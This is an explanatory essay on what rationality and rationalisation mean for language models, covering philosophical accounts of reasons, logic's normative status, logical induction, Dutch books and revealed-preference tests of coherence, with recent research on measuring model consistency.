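# Defining rationality and rationalisation for artificial minds

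## What do "rational" and "rationalise" mean?

Rationality is the quality of thinking and acting as good reasons require. Someone who carries an umbrella because the sky is black is being rational, but someone who insists the sky is clear because they want to have a picnic is not. Rationalisation imitates rationality. A person who rationalises does something for one reason and gives another that looks better. Philosophers, psychologists and economists developed both ideas to describe people, and people now apply them to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model that contradicts itself from one conversation to the next may be irrational, or it may only be a machine with variable output. Models will also usually give an argument for their answers, which raises the question of whether that argument has anything to do with how the model reached the answer.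 Settling these questions requires both facts about the model and definitions of the words.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes rationality as one of the field's most central and least well-defined concepts. Some writers use the word interchangeably with "intelligence" or even "reasonableness".

### Reasons, reasoning and rationality

A reason is a consideration that favours doing or believing something. Black clouds are a reason to carry an umbrella, and would be one even if nobody noticed them. Reasoning is a process that happens in someone over time, as when a person sees the clouds, concludes that rain is likely, remembers that she has a long walk, and picks up the umbrella. Rationality is the standard by which we judge the process or its results. People can act sensibly without reasoning, as when they snatch a hand from a hot stove, and they can reason at great length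 and still reach a foolish conclusion.

A consideration can favour an act without being what moves anyone to do it. *Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it, or what philosophers call a normative reason. But a corrupt Chancellor may introduce the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, the one for which she acts. Other reasons only explain an act. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she was unfaithful. She wasn't, so the killing is explained by the fact that he believes it and not by any fact about her conduct.

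Whether a belief is rational depends on the evidence, while whether an action is rational also depends on what the agent wants. If the chance of rain is thirty per cent, it is irrational to be sure that it will rain, but it may be rational to carry an umbrella, since getting soaked is worse than carrying a little extra weight.

Something is rational if the standards of rationality apply to it and it meets them, irrational if they apply and it fails them, and arational if they do not apply. A toaster that burns the bread may be faulty, but it is arational. (Some writers call toasters "irrational" too, which loses the distinction.) All three labels can apply to different things about the same person. Her digestion is arational, her belief in rain on seeing black clouds is rational, and her belief that a lucky coat keeps the rain off is irrational. The labels therefore apply first to particular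 states and acts, and only indirectly to whole creatures or machines. Anyone who calls a language model irrational assumes that the standards apply to it. A critic who thinks the model is arational, as a toaster is, cannot consistently call it either irrational or rational.

### Structural and substantive rationality

Structural rationality consists in having beliefs, intentions and preferences that fit together without conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates a failure of it with a man who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Intentions can also conflict with beliefs, as when a woman intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on her bike.

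Belief in astrology is a different sort of failing. An astrologer's opinions may fit together well, but the evidence is against them. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons and evidence one has. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, Lois has a piece of fish in front of her that contains salmonella, and she has no way of knowing it. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois doesn't have that reason, so she would be unlucky rather than irrational if she ate it.

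An observer can detect a structural failing from very little information. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income tax is legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they can agree that the two contradict each other without knowing anything about his circumstances. A tester can likewise catch a machine giving contradictory answers without knowing which of them is true. By contrast, an observer has to know something about the evidence to judge the astrologer irrational.

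Philosophers disagree about whether both kinds count as rationality. Broome reserves the word for the structural kind. He argues that whether a person is rational depends only on what is in her mind, but her reasons can change while her mind stays the same, as when the fish goes bad unnoticed. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that only the reasons her evidence makes available count, which accounts for Lois's case. Ralph Wedgwood goes further and holds that the two kinds are the same, because if a person's evidence consists of her own mental states, then heeding the evidence is a way of making those states cohere. That seems to stretch "cohere" too far. A baseball fan who honestly overrates the evidence that her team will win has a poorly supported belief, but that belief doesn't conflict with anything else in her mind.

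Others try to derive structural rationality from substantive rationality. On Benjamin Kiesewetter's account, a combination of attitudes is structurally irrational when it guarantees that at least one of them goes against the reasons, whatever the person's situation. No body of evidence could support both rain and no rain, so anyone who believes both has at least one belief that goes against the evidence. A counterexample involves credences, which are strengths of belief given as numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose the evidence permits a credence in rain of either 0.60 or 0.61, and therefore a credence in no rain of either 0.40 or 0.39. Someone who picks 0.61 for rain and 0.40 for no rain has two permissible credences that add up to 1.01, when the laws of probability require 1. Her credences conflict, though neither goes against the evidence. One can avoid the counterexample by denying that evidence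 is ever this permissive. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, conclude instead that structural rationality is not responsiveness to reasons of any kind.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this is a quarrel over a label. The orthodox view among those who study knowledge and belief is that ignoring one's evidence is irrational. The two failings are different enough to need separate names, and the adjectives distinguish them whichever one better deserves to be called "irrationality".

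### Judging by behaviour and judging by inner states

Two people bet on Pegasus to win the Grand National. One has studied the form of every horse in the race and the other has a hunch. Pegasus wins. The two did equally well if we judge only their behaviour, since they made the same bet at the same odds and won the same amount. But if we judge the inner states that produced the bets, only the first person was responding to information relevant to the race.

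Dictionaries define "rational" in terms of clear thought, which fits the inner reading. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, object that nobody can observe thought. They find axioms more promising, because axioms can be used to test behaviour much as arithmetic is used to check sums. Researchers in artificial intelligence have mostly focused on behaviour too. They usually define a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome it can expect, and this definition doesn't specify what goes on inside the agent.

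Judging rationality by outcomes requires somebody to say which outcome is best, and that brings inner states back into the definition. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so a player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. Pothos and Pleskac report that chimpanzees sometimes play this way. Human players sometimes decide on the basis of fairness instead. If money is the goal, chimpanzees are the more rational species, but a person who refuses an insulting offer has made no mistake if she wants fair treatment more than the money. The refusal alone does not show whether she does.

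Judgements about inner states, in turn, depend on assuming some rationality. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, to credit anything with a belief or desire is to expect it to act rationally in light of that belief or desire. An observer therefore has to find some sense in the behaviour before judging the inner states behind it.

The two ways of judging rationality usually give similar enough results for humans that nobody has to choose between them, but for machines the results can differ completely. Suppose that a language model gives sound medical advice. Two observers can agree about everything in the output and still disagree about whether the model is rational. One calls the advice rational because it is what a good doctor would recommend. The other wants to know whether the patient's symptoms influenced the advice, or whether the model reproduced a familiar paragraph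 that happened to suit the case.

### Three uses of "rationalise"

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man hoovers his house early in the morning. He sees two reasons to do it then: he will have no time later, and the noise will annoy his inconsiderate neighbour. Suppose only the second motivates him, but when the neighbour complains, he says he has a busy day.

The plea is a rationalisation in the sense familiar from psychology. The busy day may be real, and it may even be a good reason to hoover early, but he falsely presents it as the reason he did so. He may know that it wasn't his reason, or he may have persuaded himself as well.

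The philosopher Donald Davidson used the word in nearly the opposite sense. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), to rationalise an action is to explain it by the agent's real reason, which Davidson took to be a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Such a reason lets us see something "the agent saw, or thought he saw, in his action" (quoted in O'Brien, *Davidson on Justification and Rationalization*). In this sense, the man's wish to annoy his neighbour, together with his belief that the noise will do it, rationalises the hoovering. Cases like this also gave Davidson his main argument that reasons are causes. Either of the man's possible reasons would make the early hoovering intelligible, and Davidson argued that the one he acted on is the one that caused the act.

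Later writers often treat causing and rationalising as separate conditions. Asarnow (2021), in *Action and Rationalization*, uses another of Davidson's examples to explain why causing is not enough. Someone flips a switch to light the bedroom and unknowingly alerts a prowler in the garden. Flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are one event with one set of causes. But the desire for light makes sense of the act only as flipping the switch, and the person did not alert the prowler on purpose.

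Economists use "rationalise" in a sense that requires no view about anyone's motives. A utility function gives each option a number, and it rationalises a person's choices if the option she takes always has a higher number than the ones she leaves. If she picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and tea over water, a function that gives tea 3, coffee 2 and water 1 rationalises her choices. If she picks water over tea instead, no function can, because tea would need both a higher and a lower number than water. Earlier economists had struggled to say what utility was. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern avoided the question by setting out axioms about preferences and counting anyone whose preferences obey them as maximising utility. A function that ranks hoovering early above hoovering at noon rationalises what the man did, whether he acted out of spite or because his diary was full.

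From here on, "rationalise" means to give reasons for a conclusion or an act that are not what produced it, in order to justify it. This is a more exact statement of the psychologist's sense. Both parts of the definition are required, so a man who misremembers why he got up early, and has nothing to defend, is mistaken about himself but is not rationalising.

### How a language model works

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, the program samples one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so the same question can receive different answers. The probabilities are not credences. After "the moon is made of", a model may give "cheese" a high probability because the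 phrase is common, and *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the general point that these are not probabilities of propositions and do not measure how strongly a model believes anything. In pre-training, engineers adjust the network's numbers so that it better predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, from the internet and elsewhere, by people who often disagree with one another. In fine-tuning, they train it further towards the behaviour they want, for instance with examples of good answers or rewards for correct solutions. The numbers then normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the context changes. The context is the text available to the model during one conversation or task, including instructions, questions, documents and its own earlier replies. Many models also write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before the final answer. These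 steps become part of the context, so the network uses them when it computes the answer.

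## Is being rational the same as following logic?

The oldest definition of rationality is conformity to logic. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, held that its laws "prescribe universally how one should think if one is to think at all", and Kant took a similar view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*. If they were right, computers would have an advantage in being rational, since they carry out logical operations almost without error.

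The simplest form of the definition has two rules. The implication rule is that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs logically imply. The consistency rule is that people ought not to have beliefs that contradict one another. Both look hard to deny. If the premises of a valid argument are true, so is its conclusion, and if beliefs contradict one another, at least one of them is false.

### Harman's challenge

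The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that these rules conflate logic with the theory of reasoning. Logic concerns relations between propositions, which hold whether or not anyone thinks about them. For example, "Ann is at the concert" follows from "Ann is at the museum or the concert" and "Ann is not at the museum", whatever anyone believes. A theory of reasoning concerns which beliefs a person should add, keep or give up.

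Suppose a friend who believes both premises goes to the concert and finds no sign of Ann. By the implication rule, the friend ought to believe that Ann is there, but the sensible response is to give up a premise, since Ann may have gone home. Logic shows that the two premises and the belief that Ann is not at the concert can't all be true, but it doesn't determine which one the friend should give up. John Broome added that every proposition implies itself, so by the implication rule people ought to believe whatever they already believe, however carelessly they formed those beliefs.

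Harman also objected that the rule would fill the mind with clutter. If a woman is wearing blue socks, it follows that she is wearing blue socks or pigs can fly, and that she is wearing blue socks or Elvis Presley was an alien. Such consequences are endless, and it would be irrational to spend time on them.

Other consequences matter, but nobody can find them. Some theorems of arithmetic may greatly interest mathematicians but have no proof with fewer steps than there are protons in the visible universe. Steinberger (2019) points out in *Three ways in which logic might be normative* that, under the implication rule, anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic ought to believe all of these theorems too. The consistency rule has the same fault, because a contradiction can be too hard for anyone to notice. For example, Frege did not know that the axioms of his own system contradicted one another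 until Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him in 1902.

### The preface paradox

Frege held inconsistent beliefs without knowing it. In the preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, a person sees the inconsistency in her beliefs and still seems right to keep them.

A historian writes a book that makes 100 claims. She has checked each one and is 99% confident in it. She also knows that careful historians make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain an error. Her 100 claims and that remark cannot all be true. But she has no good reason to withdraw any particular claim, and it would be arrogant to withdraw the remark.

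The arithmetic supports her belief that the book contains an error. If the claims are independent, so that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely, the probability that all 100 are true is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The book therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of containing an error. With 500 claims, the chance would be over 99 per cent, and she should be more confident that the book contains an error than she is of any single claim in it.

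Her credences do not conflict. A credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.37 in all of them together is what the laws of probability require. A conflict appears only when we describe her as simply believing or disbelieving each claim, because that description leaves out her small doubts about the hundred individual claims, which add up to a large doubt that all of them are true.

### Bridge principles

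Harman concluded that logic has no special connection with how people ought to reason. In 2004 John MacFarlane replied by surveying the possible connections, which he called bridge principles. A bridge principle starts from a fact about what follows from what and ends with a norm about belief. MacFarlane varied the strength of the norm ("ought", "may" or "has a reason to"), whether it requires belief in the conclusion or only forbids disbelief, and how much of the sentence the "ought" governs. The combinations give eighteen principles. The implication rule is one of them:

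*If the premises imply the conclusion, then anyone who believes the premises ought to believe the conclusion.*

All of the objections above defeat it. A more cautious principle forbids a combination of attitudes:

*If the premises imply the conclusion, then one ought not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion.*

To disbelieve something is to reject it as false, which is more than having no opinion. Ann's friend can comply with this principle by giving up a premise. The woman in blue socks can comply by never thinking about pigs. But the principle still condemns a person who disbelieves a theorem that nobody could ever prove, and it condemns the historian, who believes each of her claims and disbelieves that they are all true. One can excuse her by weakening the "ought":

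*If the premises imply the conclusion, then one has a reason not to believe the premises while disbelieving the conclusion.*

The historian's knowledge of her own fallibility may outweigh this reason. But the principle is too lenient in easy cases. Someone who believes that it is Tuesday and that it is raining, but rejects "it is Tuesday and it is raining", has plainly made a mistake. MacFarlane thinks the obligation should be strict in such cases.

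Restricting the principles to implications that a person knows about would deal with the unprovable theorem, but MacFarlane objects that people would then have fewer obligations the less logic they knew. Steinberger answers that logic might have several different roles. It might guide a person while she reasons, set an ideal against which others measure her beliefs, or give them grounds to blame her. An ideal, unlike guidance, need not depend on what she can see. Harman wanted a theory of reasoning to offer "advice of a sort a person can take", so his points about clutter and undiscoverable proofs count against logic as a guide but not as an ideal.

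Hartry Field's principle replaces belief with credence. If a number of premises imply a conclusion, one's doubt about the conclusion should be no greater than one's doubts about all the premises added together, where doubt is 1 minus credence. In symbols, for *n* premises A₁ to Aₙ and a conclusion C:

cr(C) ≥ cr(A₁) + … + cr(Aₙ) − (*n* − 1)

Under Field's principle, a person with a credence of 0.99 that it is Tuesday and 0.99 that it is raining must have a credence of at least 0.98 in both together, so she cannot reject the pair. With the historian's 100 premises, the minimum is 99 − 99 = 0, so her 0.37 is allowed. None of the three principles about belief does as well, because none can both rule out rejecting the pair and allow the historian's doubt. But logical truths follow from no premises, which makes the minimum credence 1. Field's principle therefore requires certainty about every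 logical truth, including those that nobody can prove.

### Machines that check proofs

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs in enough detail that a program can check every step. The checker follows logic about as well as anything could, and none of Harman's objections applies to it. It doesn't accumulate clutter, because it checks only what someone submits. It also doesn't have to work out remote consequences, because someone else has to find the proof.

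A proof checker also never decides whether to accept a conclusion or give up a premise. Suppose a user adds an axiom that contradicts the others. In standard logic a contradiction implies everything, so the checker will pass a proof that 0 = 1, whereas a mathematician who saw that proof would look for the bad axiom. The checker follows logic perfectly but is still arational, because it has no beliefs to revise.

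Finding proofs is a different task. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science that Subhash Khot posed. It concerns long lists of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknown numbers, in arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Suppose that some choice of numbers satisfies 99 per cent of the equations. As the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz put it in a talk announcement in Aaronson (2026), *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, the conjecture is that finding a choice that satisfies even 1 per cent is NP-hard. This means, roughly, that a fast method for this problem would yield fast methods for a vast family of problems that most experts think have none.

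The proof came with a Lean version. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the write-up impossible to read without AI help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and the central construction struck her as "some alien craziness". By the end of October she had studied the proof closely with Khot and other colleagues, helped by an OpenAI model, and was giving talks on it. The Lean certificate, which did not change in those weeks, had established that the theorem was true before anyone could explain why.

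Lean would accept the same proof whether the system found it through deep insight or by shuffling symbols at random. This is like the earlier case of the two people who bet on Pegasus. To find the proof, the system had to choose useful steps from an endless supply of valid ones and abandon approaches that were leading nowhere. Those choices are part of what Harman called reasoning, and a logic checker can't assess them.

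### Logical omniscience

Aaronson writes that Moshkovitz never doubted that the conjecture was true, but that many of her colleagues did. The doubters were incoherent by the laws of probability. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A logical truth follows from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent agent is as sure of every logical truth as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The proof shows that the conjecture follows from the axioms of mathematics. "If the axioms hold, so does the conjecture" is therefore a logical truth, and it already was one when Khot posed the problem. Even someone with a credence of 0.999 in that statement was incoherent.

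Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. It is a poor standard for judging the doubters, who knew that able people had tried for years to prove the conjecture and failed, so their doubt was reasonable. Machines have the same limitation, because a faster computer can find longer proofs, but some will still be too long for it to find.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how probability theory leaves out what people learn by thinking. Someone may be unsure what a computer will print because she does not know what input it received, in which case she has to look. Or she may know both the input and the program but not have worked out the result, in which case she has to think. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, covers only what she learns by looking, because a coherent agent has already drawn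 every conclusion that follows from what it knows.

The paper opens with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the pattern of the prime numbers, which mathematicians had good evidence for but could not prove. Ten years later, Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's models to prove it in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians' uncertainty about the hypothesis since 1859 had therefore been logically incoherent, but it is hard to see what else they should have believed without a proof.

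### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for reasoners who do not know every logical truth. Their imagined reasoner gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises the probabilities each day, while a slow theorem prover works through the consequences of some axioms. The probabilities act as prices for shares that pay $1 if a sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 0.30 must therefore buy or sell shares in it at 30 cents.

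Traders are programs that place orders in response to each day's prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. Which winnings and losses count as possible depends on what the theorem prover has established so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

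Suppose the reasoner prices every sentence of the form "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for very large values of *n*, and that no efficient program can predict these digits. A trader can sell shares in the sentences, staking a small part of its money each time and waiting for the theorem prover to settle the bets. It pays out a dollar on about one share in ten, so it makes an average of 20 cents a share, indefinitely. If the price were 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying. To avoid exploitation, the reasoner has to move its prices towards 10 cents, which is the sensible credence for someone who hasn't calculated the digit. A similar argument shows that each price must eventually converge, because a trader could keep buying low and selling high if it swung between 40 and 60 cents for ever.

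The logical induction criterion weakens an older test that requires a rational agent to be immune to any Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that in the statistician Bruno de Finetti's version, a bookmaker can win merely by knowing a logical fact that the agent does not, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe. Logical induction admits only bookmakers who work within a time limit, and they must win without end rather than once. The paper proves that a program can meet this standard and that its probabilities become fully coherent in the limit.

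That limit may be a very long way off. The algorithm is so slow that "Logical Induction" calls its own account "ultimately impractical". The algorithm also doesn't choose what to think about. It assigns probabilities to sentences about socks and pigs along with everything else, so Harman's complaint about clutter still applies. The criterion sets no requirement for any particular day, so a logical inductor would still satisfy it if its probabilities for the first million days were replaced with nonsense. So although logical induction proves that uncertainty about logic can be principled, no finite record of answers could show that a person or a language model fails its standard.

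### Language models on easy inferences

A fair test would use inferences so short that none of Harman's excuses applies. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) gave language models 2,080 such problems. The models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from one premise in 1,120 problems and from two premises in the other 960. Of these, 640 of the single-premise problems and half of the two-premise problems concerned obligation and permission. The rest concerned what is certain or possible.

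If it is obligatory to answer your question, then it is permitted to answer it. Likewise, if it is not permitted, then it is not obligatory. These two inferences are logically equivalent, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other. Even the best models were often inconsistent on basic inferences like these. The researchers also varied the subject matter, using sentences that fitted common sense, went against it ("it is not obligatory to care for your children") or were gibberish ("it is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet"). The subject doesn't affect whether an inference is valid, but it affected the models' answers, as it affects people's. The models had particular trouble with negation in the two-premise problems, where it mattered more than whether the inference was valid.

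These were models from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those proofs do not show how consistent a model is on easy questions, because a model can write a hundred faulty proofs for each sound one and the checker will discard the faulty ones.

Researchers must also choose which logic to mark the answers against. In the standard logic of obligation, "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it", because if a statement is true, then so is any "or" statement that includes it. The same logic does not allow the inference from "you may travel to Japan or France" to "you may travel to Japan", though nearly everyone would make it. Ozeki and colleagues included both patterns to see whether models follow the logic or the human reading. A model that rejects the inference about the letter breaks a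 rule of the standard logic, but most people would reject it too, since someone who burned the letter would not have done as she was told.

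## What does coherence demand, and must a rational agent be coherent?

Logic gives rules for belief, but agents also have to choose, usually without being certain of anything. Economists, and most AI theorists after them, call an agent rational if it maximises expected utility. The expected utility of an act *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credence in each state of the world *s*:

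EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*s*) × u(outcome of *a* in *s*)

Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 8 to staying dry while carrying one, and 0 to getting soaked. If her credence in rain is 0.3, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, and leaving it at home has 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she should take it. If her credence is 0.1, leaving it has an expected utility of 9, so she should leave it.

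Nobody can read these numbers directly from inside an agent, but representation theorems make that unnecessary. Such a theorem proves that an agent's behaviour obeys certain axioms if and only if an observer can describe the agent as pursuing a single well-defined objective.

### De Finetti's theorem

Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain 0.6 too. By her own figures, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents, and so is one that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her one of each.

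| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain | gains 40 cents | loses 60 cents |
| Ticket on no rain | loses 60 cents | gains 40 cents |
| Both tickets | loses 20 cents | loses 20 cents |

This set of bets is a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, each bet in such a set is fair by the agent's own probabilities, and only the combination guarantees a loss. If her two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from her instead.

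Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that incoherent agents, and only they, are open to this. Let *p* be the agent's stated probabilities for the events E₁ to Eₙ. A bettor who stakes bᵢ on Eᵢ gains bᵢ(1 − p(Eᵢ)) if the event happens and loses bᵢp(Eᵢ) if it doesn't. A negative stake means selling a ticket rather than buying one. The theorem is:

*No set of stakes guarantees the bettor a profit if and only if some probability measure P has P(Eᵢ) = p(Eᵢ) for every event.*

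A probability measure assigns a number to each event according to the probability axioms. No event gets a number below 0, an event that is certain to happen gets 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, uses the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is. His sure-loss measure is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked:

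L(p) = max over stakes *b* of the min over states *ω* of Σ bᵢ(1[Eᵢ happens in *ω*] − p(Eᵢ)), where Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

In the rain example, the bettor's best plan is to sell half a ticket of each kind, which makes both stakes −½. If it rains, the profit is −½(1 − 0.6) − ½(0 − 0.6) = −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1. If it stays dry, the two terms change places and the profit is the same, so L(p) = 0.1.

That figure is also the smallest change that makes the stated probabilities coherent. Changing both to 0.5 moves each by 0.1, and any other way of making them coherent moves at least one of them further. Andrews and Sarkar prove in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) that the two quantities are always equal. The profit cannot be the larger of the two because, under the nearest coherent probabilities, each ticket is mispriced by at most 0.1. The bettor can therefore expect to make at most 0.1 per unit staked,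 and a guaranteed profit cannot exceed the expected profit.

Few agents meet a bookmaker this sharp, and anyone who did could refuse to bet. Defenders of the argument usually answer that the loss is only a symptom. The two tickets together are worth exactly $1 whatever the weather, yet the agent would pay $1.20 for them, so she puts two different values on the same certain dollar. (Another defence of the probability axioms appeals to accuracy and needs no bets.)

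Incoherence can also arise over time. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains on Saturday. On Thursday an agent prices it at 50 cents, but she expects that on Friday, after the next forecast, she will on average price it at 75 cents. A bookmaker buys a ticket from her for 50 cents and sells her, for 75 cents, a contract that will pay whatever she thinks the ticket is worth on Friday. On Friday the contract pays exactly enough for her to buy the ticket back, so she loses 25 cents whatever the forecast. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the most that anyone can extract in this way from an agent who may never owe more than she has. If D is the distance between her present probabilities and those she expects to have on Friday, the maximum is D/(1 + D) of her wealth. Here D is 0.25, so she can lose up to a fifth of it.

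### What "if and only if" adds

De Finetti proved that incoherent probabilities are open to a Dutch book, and that if no Dutch book exists, some probability measure fits every answer the agent gave. Testers need the second result to know when they can stop. If they check only that the probabilities of each event and its opposite add up to 1, they could miss other mistakes. Andrews and Sarkar describe a model that gave a quantity a probability of 0.4000 of falling between −1 and 0, 0.3833 between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. The sure-loss measure covers every rule of coherence at once. Andrews points out that a model which passes cannot fail any further test of coherence on the same answers, and the tester never has to find out what actually happened.

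For the same reason, passing a coherence test does not show that a forecaster is accurate. A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent. An incoherent forecaster can also be accurate in at least one sense, calibration, which means that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) sets out such a case in symbols, which a weather forecaster can illustrate. Suppose that it rains on half of all days, and that the forecaster gives rain a probability of 1 on every wet day and 0 on every dry day, but gives "no rain" a probability of 0.5 every day. Both series of forecasts are calibrated, but the two probabilities add up to 1.5 on wet days and 0.5 on dry days, when coherence requires them to add up to 1.

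### The theorems about preference

De Finetti's theorem covers beliefs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's covers preferences among lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y if she strictly prefers X, and *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness:* for all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
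- *Transitivity:* if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence:* if X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z, for any Z and any *p* between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of something else to both sides changes nothing.
- *Continuity:* if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some *p* and *q* between 0 and 1 give *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every risk of it, however small.

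*An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y.*

Utility in this sense is a record of trade-offs. Suppose a woman prefers a week in Rome to a week in Leeds, and Leeds to staying at home. Give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she would swap Leeds for a gamble between Rome and home when the chance of Rome is above 0.4, but not when it is below, Leeds has a utility of 0.4. The axioms guarantee that such a threshold exists and that numbers found this way fit all her other preferences. Leonard Savage later proved a theorem that derives an agent's credences as well as her utilities from her preferences.

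A tester can never collect preferences among all possible lotteries. Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967 needs only a finite list of purchases. At prices p_t, the agent buys the bundle of goods x_t and spends p_t · x_t. If she could have afforded another bundle x_s at those prices, her purchase reveals that she likes x_t at least as much as x_s. Such comparisons can also form chains. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) is:

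*Whenever one comparison or a chain of them reveals that the agent likes x_t at least as much as x_s, p_s · x_t ≥ p_s · x_s.*

In other words, x_t must not have been strictly cheaper than x_s on the day when she bought x_s. Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function by which each purchase was the best bundle she could afford. (A concave function is one by which extra goods never add more than earlier ones did.)

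Suppose that on Monday coffee costs $1 and cake costs $2, and a customer spends $10 on two coffees and four cakes. On Tuesday the prices swap, and she spends $10 on four coffees and two cakes. Each bundle would have cost only $8 on the other day. Her purchases therefore reveal a preference for each bundle over the other, which no utility function can fit. To measure the size of such a failure, Andrews uses an index of Afriat's that counts a bundle as affordable only if it costs no more than some fraction *e* of what the agent spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of *e* that remove the contradictions. For this customer it is 0.8, and Andrews's penalty is 1 minus the index, or 0.2.

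An agent may pass both tests and still fail to combine her beliefs with her preferences. Suppose a ticket paying $1 if it rains costs 60 cents, and a ticket paying $1 if it is sunny costs 30 cents. With $15 to spend, she buys 20 rain tickets and 10 sun tickets. Later the prices are swapped, and with $150 to spend she buys 100 rain tickets and 200 sun tickets. These purchases satisfy GARP, because she could not have afforded the second bundle the first time. But a risk-averse agent buys more of the more expensive ticket only if she thinks its weather is more likely. Her first purchase therefore makes sense only if she expects rain, and her second only if she expects sun. Andrews's third measure rests on a 2015 theorem by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, which gives the exact condition under which one set of credences and one concave utility function fit all of an agent's purchases.

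Andrews proposes using these measures to train language models as well as to test them, but he notes that somebody has to choose the axioms. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. No single credence about the second urn fits this preference, because it would have to put both red and black below one half. The preference therefore violates expected utility theory, though some caution about unknown odds might be a virtue in a machine.

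### Money pumps and the case for coherence

A representation theorem shows what obeying the axioms is equivalent to, but not why anyone should obey them. The usual reason is that agents who disobey can face a certain loss. Consider someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She has A. She pays a cent to exchange it for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. She now has A again but is three cents poorer, and the same trades can be repeated.

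Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) examines whether money pumps like this one can support all of expected utility theory. He requires that the agent know in advance what choices she will face, because an agent could lose through ignorance even if nothing is wrong with her preferences.

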